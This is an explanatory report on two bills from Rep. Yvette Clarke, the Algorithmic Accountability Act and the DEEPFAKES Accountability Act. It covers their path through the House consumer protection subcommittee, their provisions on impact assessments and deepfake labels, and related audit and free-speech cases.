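# The Algorithmic Accountability Act and deepfake bills before the House consumer protection subcommittee

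## The subcommittee and what happened to the bills sent to it

Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, has introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act and the DEEPFAKES Accountability Act several times in the US House since 2019. The first would make companies assess the automated systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. The second would require labels on deepfakes, which are recordings or images, made mainly by technical means, that seem to show a person saying or doing something they did not. Neither bill has become law. Versions of both went to the consumer protection subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. No record was found of a markup of either bill there. At a markup, members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it on.

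### The subcommittee and its remit

The subcommittee has had three names since 2019: Consumer Protection and Commerce from 2019 to 2022; Innovation, Data, and Commerce in 2023 and 2024; and Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade since 2025. Some databases apply the newest name to old referrals, so a bill from 2021 can appear under a name the subcommittee did not yet have.

According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Activity Report of the Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2025), which covers 2023 and 2024, the subcommittee handled interstate and foreign commerce, consumer protection, privacy, data security, product safety, product liability, motor vehicle safety, travel, tourism and the regulation of time. It also handled the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The Algorithmic Accountability Act belongs there because the FTC would write and enforce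 its rules.

Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat, chaired the subcommittee when it took up Clarke's bill in 2022. Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, chaired it in the next Congress, with Schakowsky as ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. Clarke was vice chair of the full committee in 2019 and 2020, when her party held the majority, and sat on the subcommittee in 2023 and 2024.

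### How a bill gets from referral to markup

Referral assigns a bill to a committee or subcommittee but does not require that body to act on it. Under the 2023 committee rules, a bill referred to Energy and Commerce had to go to the appropriate subcommittee within two weeks, unless the full committee acted first or voted to keep it. The subcommittee could then hold hearings, mark up the bill and report it back, but the rules set no deadline for any of these steps.

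In practice the chairs decide. The chair of the full committee can call extra meetings and cancel the regular monthly one after consulting the ranking member. Subcommittee chairs need the full chair's approval for the dates of their own hearings and markups. The House committee's *Activity Report of the Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2020) shows that the 2019 rules had the same provisions. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, chaired the full committee in 2019 and 2020 and at the time of the 2022 hearing. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Washington Republican, chaired it in 2023 and 2024. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, has chaired it since January 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *United States House Committee on Energy and Commerce*.

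When the subcommittee does act on a bill, it can act quickly. McMorris Rodgers, then in the minority, introduced House bill H.R. 4779 on October 22, 2019, to extend a law on cross-border spam and fraud. The subcommittee received the bill on October 23 and held a hearing on October 24. It marked up the bill on November 14 and sent it to the full committee, which held its own markup on November 20. The House passed the bill in December, the Senate passed it in September 2020, and the president signed it that October.

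H.R. 2211 is an even closer comparison, since it was introduced on the same day as Clarke's first algorithm bill and went to the same subcommittee. Legilist (2019) records a hearing on it in June 2019, a subcommittee markup on July 10 and a full committee markup a week later. H.R. 2211 had reached the House floor by mid-September, while Clarke's bill had not advanced since April.

The House sent each version of the deepfake bill first to the Judiciary Committee and "in addition" to Energy and Commerce and to Homeland Security. Each committee considers only the provisions within its own jurisdiction, for a period that the Speaker of the House sets. The 2021 version had provisions for more than one of these committees. It would have created new crimes carrying up to five years in prison and a task force at the Department of Homeland Security. A favorable vote in the consumer protection subcommittee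 would therefore have dealt with only part of the bill.

Unfinished bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, and to try again, the sponsor has to introduce a new bill with a new number. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

### The seven House versions

Clarke introduced the first Algorithmic Accountability Act in April 2019. *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019), a page in ProPublica's database of bills, lists 31 cosponsors, all Democrats. Clarke and two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Cory Booker, then revised the text after talking to dozens of experts and advocacy groups, according to her office's *Clarke, Wyden and Booker Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022). The revised bill had more cosponsors. ProPublica's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022) lists 38, while the bill tracker LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of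 2022* (2022) lists 40 Democratic sponsors including Clarke, or 39 cosponsors.

The number of cosponsors fell to 15 for the 2023 bill, according to ProPublica's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), and recovered to 30 for the 2025 bill, according to LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025). Of those 30, 21 signed on at the start and nine joined later.

By contrast, the deepfake bill's cosponsors fell from 28 in LegiScan's *DEEP FAKES Accountability Act* (2019) to one, Glenn Ivey of Maryland, in LegiScan's *DEEPFAKES Accountability Act* (2023). The Lobby's *DEEP FAKES Accountability Act* (2021) gives the referrals for the version in between but not the number of cosponsors. The 2023 bill appears to be the latest House version.

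| Bill | Introduced | Cosponsors | Committee referrals | Subcommittee referrals | Last listed action | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Accountability Act, H.R. 2231 | April 10, 2019 | 31 D, 0 R | Energy and Commerce | Consumer Protection and Commerce | Subcommittee referral, April 11, 2019 | ProPublica |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act, H.R. 6580 | February 3, 2022 | 38 or 39 D, 0 R | Energy and Commerce | Consumer Protection and Commerce | Subcommittee referral, February 4, 2022 (hearing on March 1 not listed) | ProPublica, LegiScan |
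| Algorithmic Accountability Act, H.R. 5628 | September 21, 2023 | 15 D, 0 R | Energy and Commerce | Innovation, Data, and Commerce | Subcommittee referral, September 22, 2023 | ProPublica |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act, H.R. 5511 | September 19, 2025 | 30 D, 0 R | Energy and Commerce | None listed | Committee referral, September 19, 2025 | LegiScan |
| DEEP FAKES Accountability Act, H.R. 3230 | June 12, 2019 | 28 D, 0 R | Judiciary; Energy and Commerce; Homeland Security | Consumer Protection and Commerce (June 13); one each in Homeland Security and Judiciary | Judiciary subcommittee referral, June 28, 2019 | LegiScan |
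| DEEP FAKES Accountability Act, H.R. 2395 | April 8, 2021 | No count given | Judiciary; Energy and Commerce; Homeland Security | Consumer Protection and Commerce (April 9); one each in Homeland Security and Judiciary | Judiciary subcommittee referral, October 19, 2021 | The Lobby |
| DEEPFAKES Accountability Act, H.R. 5586 | September 20, 2023 | 1 D, 0 R | Judiciary; Energy and Commerce; Homeland Security | Two in Homeland Security; none listed in Energy and Commerce | Homeland Security subcommittee referrals, September 20, 2023 | LegiScan |

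The similarly named *Algorithm Accountability Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), H.R. 6266, is a different bill. It was introduced in November 2025 and concerns the legal liability of social media platforms.

The current algorithm bill, H.R. 5511, has no subcommittee referral on record. U.S. Congress' *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) lists only the full committee, and LegiScan still showed nothing further at the end of August 2026. This probably doesn't reflect special treatment, since two other technology bills from December 2025 have the same kind of entry in LegiScan's *US HB6356* (2025) and The Lobby's *Deepfake Liability Act* (2025). The subject of H.R. 5511 falls within the subcommittee's traditional remit, but it would be wrong to describe the bill as pending there.

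It is also unclear whether the 2023 deepfake bill ever reached the consumer protection subcommittee, though the 2019 and 2021 versions certainly did. Its official text confirms that it went first to Judiciary and also to Energy and Commerce (U.S. Congress, 2023), but both subcommittees that LegiScan lists belong to Homeland Security. Under its two-week rule, Energy and Commerce should have sent the bill to one of its own subcommittees too, as it did with Clarke's algorithm bill, introduced one day later.

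### The hearing of March 1, 2022

One of the seven versions, H.R. 6580, is known to have had a hearing. The subcommittee considered it with four other bills on March 1, 2022, less than a month after Clarke introduced it. House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Hearing on "Holding Big Tech Accountable"* (2022) lists all five. Two of the four came from other Democrats: a ban on advertising based on tracking people, and a bill on the transparency and oversight of large platforms. The remaining two, from Republicans, dealt with law enforcement online.

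Schakowsky opened by saying that it was time to regulate. She said Clarke's bill would require technology companies that use artificial intelligence to assess how their algorithms affect consumers. Pallone argued that regular reports to the FTC would help ensure that machine learning is used fairly and without discrimination.

The Republican leaders were less enthusiastic. *Another Hearing On “Big Tech” But With Proposed Legislation* (2022), from the newsletter The Wavelength, reported that Bilirakis warned the Democratic bills would worsen services for consumers, reduce innovation and entrench the largest companies, especially Google. He spoke of the three bills together, so it is unclear how much of this he meant for Clarke's. He also wanted the committee to stop working on "one-off" bills and write a comprehensive privacy law with a single national standard. McMorris Rodgers addressed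 the subject of H.R. 6580 more directly, saying she wanted the committee to study artificial intelligence in much greater depth before regulating it. She also objected that one of the bills would give the FTC sweeping new authority before Congress had examined how the agency used its existing powers.

Of the four witnesses, Mutale Nkonde, chief executive of the advocacy group AI for the People, most clearly endorsed the Algorithmic Accountability Act. Nkonde argued that Congress should pass it because algorithms harm people in protected classes (the groups that civil rights law covers) well beyond social media. Laurel Lehman of Consumer Reports asked for much of what such a law might contain: more transparency about data and decisions, better testing and auditing standards where algorithms have significant legal effects, and a way for people to contest the result. Katie McInnis of the search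 company DuckDuckGo focused on the advertising ban, and Mike Duffey of the Florida Department of Law Enforcement discussed police access to evidence that technology companies hold.

Members mostly questioned their own side's witnesses. Democrats turned to Nkonde, Lehman and McInnis, and Republicans almost exclusively to Duffey. The Wavelength compared the result to two different hearings spliced together. Russia had invaded Ukraine days earlier, and Russian disinformation took up part of the session. S&P Global (2022) still reported that Clarke's bill "got a lot of attention" and that Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, was among those who raised the growing role of artificial intelligence in real-world decisions.

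Afterwards Schakowsky told reporters that she hoped for a vote in the spring and was confident of bipartisan agreement. In *Lawmakers are talking the talk on Big Tech accountability* (2022), Nathalie Maréchal of the research and advocacy group Ranking Digital Rights predicted that at least some of the bills would get out of committee, but questioned how serious the leaders of either party were about passing them.

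H.R. 6580 never received a vote, as far as the records show. The subcommittee marked up eight bills on June 23, according to House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *117th Congress*, but H.R. 6580's history doesn't list it as one of them. That year, the committee approved the comprehensive privacy bill that members of both parties had called for. BillTrack50's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022) marks Clarke's bill dead on January 3, 2023, the day the 117th Congress ended.

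Bill trackers can also omit hearings. ProPublica and LegiScan both list the February referral as the last action on H.R. 6580, but the official printed record, U.S. Congress' *Holding Big Tech Accountable* (2022), confirms that the hearing took place. The lack of a hearing in a tracker is therefore weak evidence that none occurred. The lack of a markup is better evidence, because a markup normally produces a vote and, if the bill advances through the full committee, a written report.

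### How unusual is it for a bill to stop here?

Most bills sent to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce do not become law. In 2019 and 2020 the House referred 2,222 bills to the committee, and at least 27 measures, or about 1.2 percent, had become law by the time the committee filed its report at the end of 2020. The committee and its six subcommittees held a total of 129 hearings and 23 markups. Because one markup can cover many bills, these totals don't show what share of bills reached a markup, though it was larger than the share that became law.

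The 1.2 percent figure somewhat understates the bills' success. Several measures were still awaiting the president's signature, and Congress often enacts a bill by adding its text to another one. A tourism bill from this subcommittee was enacted this way as part of a spending law. The spending package for 2021 also included H.R. 8132, which required the FTC and the Commerce Department to study artificial intelligence and other new technologies and make recommendations. That requirement was much lighter than the duties Clarke's bill would place on companies.

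H.R. 6580 got a hearing, which put it ahead of bills that were only referred. But a hearing did not guarantee a markup, even for a bill from the committee's chair. Pallone was chair when he introduced H.R. 2741, a large infrastructure bill, in May 2019. It got a hearing one week later and no further action in that Congress.

A bill can also advance when its sponsor is in the minority party. In 2023 and 2024, when Republicans controlled the committee, the communications subcommittee and then the full committee approved bills from the Democrats Doris Matsui, Darren Soto and Pallone with no votes against. Those bills dealt with wireless networks and satellites and had support from both parties. All the cosponsors of Clarke's bills were Democrats in the six versions with a published count. But four of the seven versions date from 2019 to 2022, when Democrats ran the committee and could have scheduled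 a markup without Republican consent.

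## What the Algorithmic Accountability Act would require of companies

The 2025 version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act would apply to large companies and some of their suppliers. Each company would have to send the FTC a summary of its assessment before it starts using a new system, and another every year. Companies would not need the FTC's permission to use a system, and the bill doesn't ban any type of system outright.

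Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced the Senate companion, S. 2164, on June 25, 2025, about three months before Clarke introduced H.R. 5511 in the House. Except where noted, this section describes the Senate text on Congress.gov. Congress Docket, a website with section-by-section summaries of bills, lists the same thresholds, reports and deadlines for the House version. The two versions differ mainly in how they define the systems they regulate.

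### Who and what the bill covers

The Senate text defines an automated decision system as any system, software or process that uses computation whose result serves as a basis for a decision or judgment. This includes machine learning and ordinary statistics, but not web hosting, data storage or other infrastructure that has no influence on the outcome. Because the result need only be "a basis" for the decision, a company probably couldn't avoid the bill by having an employee sign off on what the software recommends.

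The bill covers systems used for critical decisions, which are decisions with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on a person's access to certain services, or on the cost or terms of those services. The services are education, employment, essential utilities, family planning, financial services, health care, housing and legal services, and the FTC could add comparable ones by rule. When a company uses an automated decision system to make a critical decision, the bill calls the whole procedure an "augmented critical decision process". At a lender, for example, the credit-scoring software would be the system, and the procedure for approving loans with it would be the process.

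A company that runs such a process is a covered entity if it meets any one of these tests:

- It has more than $50 million in average annual gross receipts.
- It has more than $250 million in equity value.
- It uses identifying information about more than 1 million consumers, households or consumer devices to develop or deploy automated decision systems or processes.
- A company that meets one of the tests above substantially owns, operates or controls it.

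The bill would set a lower threshold for suppliers, at $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity value. A supplier is a company that provides an automated decision system that it built, or reasonably expects, to be used in critical decisions by a company in the upper tier. The financial tests cover a three-year period, and the dollar amounts would rise with inflation. A company that falls below the thresholds would remain a covered entity for three years.

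The bill applies only to businesses under the FTC's general jurisdiction. The FTC's founding statute excludes banks and federal credit unions, among others, so a mortgage broker could be a covered entity while a bank using the same software would not be.

### What an impact assessment must contain

The impact assessment is an ongoing study. The bill lists 12 tasks for it and lets the FTC add others. For a new process, the company would first describe how it made the same decision before, the known harms and failures of that method, and what it expects the automated system to improve.

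Much of the remaining work is testing. The company must state what it considers successful performance, test the system, and compare the test results with performance in real use. If it skips any of this, it must explain why. Where it has the information, it must also evaluate whether the system performs differently by race, color, sex, gender, age, disability, religion, family status, socioeconomic status or veteran status, or by combinations of these. Companies often don't record such characteristics, so the bill anticipates that they may use proxies such as ZIP Codes.

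The company must also record where its data came from, whether people consented to its use, how well it represents the population, and which alternatives the company considered. It has to test privacy and security risks, train staff on known harms, and consider whether to limit or prohibit some uses of the system. It must consult employees and outsiders, such as advocates for affected groups, and record which of their recommendations it rejected and why.

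The provisions on consumer rights would require a company to assess how far it gives people notice, a way to opt out, an explanation of the decision and a chance to contest it, but the text does not directly require it to offer any of these. A company with no appeals process could therefore comply with this part by reporting that it has none.

If a company finds a likely material negative impact, it must document how it responded. If it leaves the impact in place, it must explain why, including what "non-discriminatory, compelling interest" justifies doing so and why it can't serve that interest another way.

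### What the FTC and the public would see

The company would have to keep the full assessment for three years after it stops using the system. It would send the FTC only a summary, once before deploying a new system or process and then every year. The summary would cover the decision involved, the system's purpose, test results, differences in performance between groups, data sources, likely harms and the steps taken to reduce them. It would also list any required tasks the company found infeasible. The FTC would share these reports privately with other relevant federal agencies.

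The public would see much less. The FTC would run a searchable online repository, updated every quarter, listing each company's name, the decision it automates, any publicly stated prohibited uses and a link to instructions for contesting a decision or opting out. Where possible, it would also list data sources and the types of performance metrics used. It wouldn't have to include bias test results or the harms the company identified. The FTC would also publish a yearly report, limited to broad trends, aggregate statistics and anonymized lessons.

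A rejected job applicant could therefore use the repository to learn that an employer screens candidates with software, and perhaps how to appeal, but probably not whether the software rejects older people more often.

### An example: tenant screening

Suppose a vendor with $8 million in average annual receipts licenses software that scores rental applicants. A landlord with $200 million in receipts uses the scores to decide whom to accept. Both companies would have duties under the bill.

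| | Landlord, $200 million in receipts | Vendor, $8 million in receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Why the bill applies | It uses an automated system for housing decisions and exceeds $50 million | It exceeds $5 million and supplies a system for critical decisions to a company in the upper tier |
| What it assesses | Its process for choosing tenants, before and after deployment | The scoring software |
| What it sends the FTC | A summary report before it starts using a new process, then one each year | A summary report before it offers a new system, then one each year |
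| What it tells the other company | That it is a covered entity | Nothing specified |

The vendor's receipts are far below $50 million, but the lower tier covers it because its customer is in the upper tier. The vendor is covered even if it screens no one itself, since "deploy" in the bill includes offering a system for sale or license. If it sold only to landlords too small for the upper tier, the lower tier would not cover it. The landlord may have to assess the software as well as its own process, because "deploy" also includes use.

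Each company lacks some of the information it needs for a full assessment. The landlord may not know how the vendor built the score, and the vendor may not know what cutoff the landlord applies. The bill would let both record such gaps as reasons they couldn't complete a task. When writing its rules, the FTC would also have to consider that companies may need information from their suppliers.

The *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023 Summary*, from Sen. Ron Wyden's office, cites a lawsuit over a tenant-screening system. The suit alleged that the system disproportionately rejected Black and Hispanic applicants because it relied on credit history and ignored federally funded housing vouchers. The bill would require the vendor and landlord in such a case to look for this pattern, report it if they found it, and try to correct it.

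### Enforcement and timetable

The FTC would treat a violation as a breach of one of its rules on unfair or deceptive practices, with the penalties available under the FTC Act. State attorneys general and other authorized state officials could sue on behalf of residents, normally after notifying the FTC. The bill doesn't give individuals a right to sue. It also leaves state and local laws in place, so companies could face stricter rules in some states.

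The bill would create a Bureau of Technology at the FTC, led by a chief technologist. The FTC chair would have to appoint at least 50 people to the new bureau within two years and could hire 25 more for the enforcement division of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection. The bill authorizes whatever sums are necessary, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

The FTC would have two years from enactment to issue the rules, which would take effect two years after that, so companies could have four years to prepare. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, and the FTC took the full two years, it would issue the rules on July 1, 2029, and companies would have to comply from July 1, 2031. The repository would open by December 28, 2031, and the FTC's first annual report would be due by July 1, 2032.

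How much the bill would require of companies depends partly on two phrases. The first, "to the extent possible", qualifies every assessment task, the consultation with outsiders and the contents of the summary reports. It spares companies impossible duties, but it also lets them decide that a difficult test is infeasible. They would have to document that decision and report it to the FTC, which could challenge it.

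The second is the duty to "attempt to eliminate or mitigate" likely material negative impacts that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company must try in a timely manner, but the bill doesn't require it to succeed or to withdraw the system if it fails. The FTC would have a clear case against a company that never ran an assessment, but a harder one against a company that found a disparity, made a modest change and explained why it went no further. Existing civil rights laws might still make the remaining disparity illegal.

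### How the bill has changed since 2019

According to the Congressional Record (2019), the first version applied to entities that "use, store, or share personal information" and required studies of both automated decision systems and data protection. Its duties centered on "high-risk" systems, which included those that handled certain sensitive data or monitored large public places. Companies had to reasonably address the problems they found, but they didn't have to publish anything.

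The 2022 rewrite shifted the focus from the data a system uses to the decision it affects. The terms "critical decision" and "augmented critical decision process" appear in the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 Section-by-Section* from Sen. Tammy Baldwin's office and remain in the current Senate bill. The sponsors also added provisions for the public repository and 75 FTC staff, as Rep. Yvette Clarke's office (2022) announced. *Lawmakers Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act* (Hendrix, 2022) reports that the Bureau of Technology also dates from that version.

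The 2023 bill kept this structure. *Wyden, Booker and Clarke Introduce Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Sen. Ron Wyden's office, emphasized that the bill covered generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) when companies use it for critical decisions.

In 2025 the House and Senate texts diverged. Government Publishing Office records show that the official title of the 2023 House bill still referred to automated decision systems, while the title of H.R. 5511 refers to "certain algorithms". The text of H.R. 5511 uses the term "covered algorithm", which Congress Docket summarizes as a computational process that uses machine learning, natural language processing, artificial intelligence or similar techniques and affects consequential actions. Those actions include creating products, ranking information, making decisions and helping people make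 them.

The change could affect borderline cases. A landlord's simple points table, with fixed values for income and rental history, fits the Senate's broad definition if software calculates the total. It might not fit the House definition, depending on how the FTC interpreted "similar techniques". The House definition also expressly mentions ranking and product creation, which the Senate text covers only if the result serves as a basis for a decision or judgment. The thresholds and the list of critical decisions are essentially the same in both versions.

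### The arguments for and against

Civil rights, consumer and privacy groups have been the bill's main supporters. Rep. Yvette Clarke's office (2025) lists six endorsers of the current version: AI for the People, Color of Change, the Consumer Federation of America, Demand Progress, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. EPIC has backed the bill since 2019 (EPIC, 2025). Consumer Reports, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the engineering association IEEE endorsed the 2022 and 2023 versions.

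Supporters mainly argue that people and regulators can't challenge systems they don't know about. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America described a "vast information imbalance" between individuals and the organizations that use AI. Senator Cory Booker, a cosponsor, pointed to hospital software that understated the health needs of Black patients and to hiring tools that discriminated against women.

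Joshua New of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objected in *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act* (2019) that the first version would treat harmless uses of data as high-risk. For example, a clothing retailer that used data on customers' gender to allocate floor space might have needed an assessment. The later focus on critical decisions largely resolves this problem, since floor space doesn't significantly affect anyone's access to housing, work or credit. But the current list of critical decisions is still broad. It includes short-term lodging and "workers management", which could cover software that sets shifts.

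The cost of compliance is harder to judge before the FTC writes its rules. New argued that companies update software constantly and couldn't assess every minor change. The current bill would require ongoing assessment and an annual report, and the FTC would have to consider the administrative burden and help companies decide which systems to assess first. It is unclear how large an update would have to be to create a "new" system that needs a report before deployment. In its summary, Sen. Ron Wyden's office defends the bill as a targeted measure that avoids a new agency, burdensome licensing and broad new categories of liability. Mökander, Juneja, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 vs. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also considered the 2022 version pragmatic on the whole, but saw room for improvement.

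New objected most fundamentally to the bill's focus on algorithms. He argued that if a decision can seriously harm someone, the law should apply the same standard whether a person or a computer makes it, and that stricter rules for computers would discourage useful automation. Wyden answered that discrimination by a landlord is already illegal and that a flawed algorithm can do the same damage out of sight. The bill also requires companies to compare a new automated process with the one it replaces, so an assessment could show that the software is fairer than the staff. But a company that relied entirely on human judgment would not have to assess anything. New is therefore right that the bill treats human and automated decisions differently, though supporters can reasonably reply that one system may repeat the same error across thousands of applications.

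Some of the bill's supporters have a different worry, that companies would be checking themselves. Arisha Hatch of Color of Change endorsed the 2022 version but called companies' own audits only "a first step". The bill lists independent auditing as one possible way to consult outsiders but does not require it. The sponsors rely instead on enforcement staff, the public repository and reports to the FTC. New also wanted more openness and suggested publishing the assessments with trade secrets removed, but he would have made them voluntary, with some protection from liability for companies that took part.

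### Evidence from New York City's audit law

New York City already has a narrower law that does require outside audits. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use for hiring and promotion. An independent auditor must check each tool for race and gender bias every year, and the employer must post the results and notify applicants.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites and job listings of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. The students found reports from 18 employers, about 5 percent, and notices from 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have concluded that the law didn't cover theirs. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion,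 and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell which explanation is right.

Clarke's bill would reduce this problem because its definition is broader, covered companies would have to report to a regulator, and large customers would have to identify themselves to their vendors. But it also relies on companies to recognize that they are covered and to file, so the FTC would need to look for those that don't.

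New York City's experience suggests that finding violations takes effort. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

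## The DEEPFAKES Accountability Act and the deepfake law that Congress passed

Clarke's deepfake bill also relies on disclosure, but its main duties would fall on the people who make deepfakes, including individuals acting on their own. They would have to label a harmful deepfake before putting it online, and could face fines, lawsuits or prison if they didn't. Congress has not acted on the bill, but in 2025 it passed a narrower law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes platforms remove intimate images shared without consent.

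The description below follows the official text of the 2023 version, H.R. 5586.

### What would need a label

The labeling rules apply to what the bill calls an "advanced technological false personation record". A deepfake qualifies only if a reasonable person would believe it, given its quality and where it appears, and the person it shows did not consent. It must also show a "material activity", which means speech or conduct that tends to cause perceptible harm to someone or to society. The listed harms include financial loss, incitement of violence, embarrassment and the alteration of a public policy debate. Deepfakes of dead people count only if they are substantially likely to further a crime or to interfere improperly in an official proceeding, a policy debate or an election.

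An impressionist who mimics a politician would not need to label the recording, because a deepfake must depend substantially on technical means. The labeling duty would also apply only to makers who intend or know that the recording will be distributed online.

The bill requires visible or spoken labels and, for moving images, content provenance technology, which marks the file itself as altered or AI-generated.

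| Type of deepfake | Label | Provenance technology |
|---|---|---|
| Video with sound | At least one spoken statement, a written statement along the bottom throughout, and a link or icon; both statements describe the alteration | Required |
| Image or silent video | A written statement along the bottom throughout, plus a description of the alteration or a link or icon | Required for video only |
| Audio | A spoken statement and description at the start, repeated in recordings longer than two minutes | Not required |

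The broadest exception to the labeling requirement covered content that a reasonable person wouldn't take for real in its context, such as a parody show, a historical reenactment or a fictional film. Others covered unfinished work, recordings of real people without substantial digital changes, and edits of existing films or music in which the performer agreed to appear. Federal employees could also omit labels for public safety or national security.

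The provenance duty would still apply despite these exceptions. Only the Attorney General could lift it, by regulation, for whole classes of recordings. A deepfake video that the government made for a security operation would therefore need provenance technology unless the Attorney General had exempted its class.

Producers could ask the Attorney General in advance whether a planned work needed a label. The Attorney General would have to answer within 30 days and could not take action against a producer who relied on the answer in good faith. Producers could also petition for waivers for further categories of work if they showed that compliance would impede activities the First Amendment protects.

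### Penalties and lawsuits

Leaving off a required label, or removing one from a deepfake in order to distribute it, would be a crime only in certain circumstances. The person would have to act knowingly and in one of these ways:

- with intent to humiliate or harass the person shown, in a visual deepfake with sexual content;
- with intent to cause violence, incite armed or diplomatic conflict, or interfere in an official proceeding such as an election, if the deepfake posed a credible threat of doing so;
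- in the course of crimes related to fraud, false personation or identity theft;
- on behalf of a foreign power, with intent to influence a US policy debate or election, or to do something else that power may not lawfully do.

The maximum sentence would be five years in prison. Because the crime concerns the label, someone who correctly labeled a sexual deepfake would not commit it. The bill would leave other laws against such content in force, including stricter state laws. It would also extend federal identity fraud and impersonation laws to deepfakes.

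The civil penalty of up to $150,000 per record would not require a malicious purpose. A person shown in an unlabeled deepfake could also sue the maker for actual damages and certain profits, or for a fixed minimum if that was higher. The minimum would be $50,000 if the person suffered harm or faced a tangible risk of it, $100,000 if the deepfake also showed extreme or outrageous conduct, and $150,000 if it contained explicit sexual images intended to humiliate or harass. Courts would have to let victims file under seal if publicity was likely to embarrass or harm them.

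Often the victim can't find the person who made a deepfake, or the maker is beyond the reach of US courts. In those cases, the bill would let the victim sue the deepfake itself, in what is called an in rem action, in the district where the victim lives. If the maker was unknown, the victim would first have to make a reasonable search and publish a notice. The court could declare that the events shown were probably false and the labels were missing, and could order the maker to forfeit profits. It couldn't award damages or order a website to delete the file. The main benefit would probably be an official finding that the victim could show to an employer, a platform or a news organization.

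### An example: a cloned candidate

Suppose a campaign consultant clones a candidate's voice and posts a three-minute recording in which she seems to admit taking bribes. The recording sounds real and isn't labeled as fake.

The consultant had to include a spoken statement and a short description of the alteration at the start of the recording. Because the recording runs past two minutes, he also had to repeat both later, most naturally in the final minute. He didn't need provenance technology, because the recording has no moving image.

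| Consequence | What someone would have to prove | Malicious purpose needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty of up to $150,000 | He made the recording, meant or knew that it would go online, and left off the labels | No |
| Private damages of at least $50,000 | The same, plus harm or a tangible risk of harm to the candidate | No |
| Private damages of at least $100,000 | The same, plus that the recording showed extreme or outrageous conduct, as a bribery confession might | No |
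| Up to five years in prison | He knowingly left off the labels to interfere in the election, and the recording posed a credible threat of doing so | Yes |

The $150,000 minimum for private damages would not apply, because it covers only visual sexual content. If the consultant worked for a foreign government, prosecutors would still have to prove his intent but not the credible threat.

### Duties on toolmakers and platforms

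Section 3 of the bill would apply to anyone who develops a commercial product and reasonably believes that people will use it to make deepfakes. The product would have to be able to add labels and provenance technology, and users would have to acknowledge their legal obligations. But the software wouldn't have to add the labels automatically.

Section 10 would require online platforms to have the same capability and a system for detecting deepfakes. It doesn't exempt small platforms, and it doesn't require any platform to remove content. Both sections use the broad term "deepfake", so they would also cover consensual and harmless deepfakes that need no label. The FTC would enforce both sections as rules on unfair or deceptive practices.

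The FTC's role is probably why the House sent the bill to Energy and Commerce as well as Judiciary, though the referral doesn't give a reason. The Office of Congresswoman Yvette D. Clarke (2023) described the platform duties as new that year but didn't say the same of the duty on toolmakers, so Section 3 is the likelier explanation for the earlier referrals. This is an inference, and Energy and Commerce may have had a broader claim to the subject. In 2019 it was the only House committee to receive the Deepfakes Report Act, which gave the FTC nothing to enforce.

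### Would malicious makers use labels?

People who make deepfakes to deceive others have a strong reason not to label them. Clarke responded that the bill would set a baseline "so we can discern who is intending to harm us," Good Morning America reported. But viewers couldn't rely on that baseline, because a video without a label might be genuine, exempt or illegal. The labeling requirement would be more useful after a deepfake had done harm, when the victim could sue over the missing label without having to prove what the maker intended.

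Someone would still have to identify a deepfake's maker. Szabo (2024), general counsel of the trade association NetChoice, argued in *Testimony of Carl Szabo* that this is a matter of enforcement and that existing laws already cover most malicious deepfakes. His main example was a robocall that used a clone of President Joe Biden's voice before New Hampshire's 2024 primary. The voice authentication company Pindrop traced the audio to software from ElevenLabs, which suspended the account responsible.

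The case supports Szabo's point about tracing more than his argument about existing law. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the state charges in 2025. Clarke's bill might not have led to a better result, since its labeling duty covers recordings meant for the internet and the calls went out by phone.

### Labels and free speech

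The constitutional objection is more serious. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839, a California law on deceptive election content. One of the plaintiffs, Christopher Kohls, had made a parody video with an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections but found the law vague and not the least restrictive means of doing so. The law punished deepfakes that could hurt a candidate but not those that could help one, and it gave candidates and broadcasters easier rules than other speakers.

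AB 2839 allowed satire only with a disclaimer. *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page from the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, quotes the ruling that such a label would "kill the joke" and was by itself an undue burden. The institute also says the required text was too large to fit on his videos.

Clarke's bill avoids some of these problems. It requires no label on obvious parody, applies beyond elections, and lets only the person shown sue for damages, whereas AB 2839 let any recipient sue. It also permits a false recording if the maker labels it.

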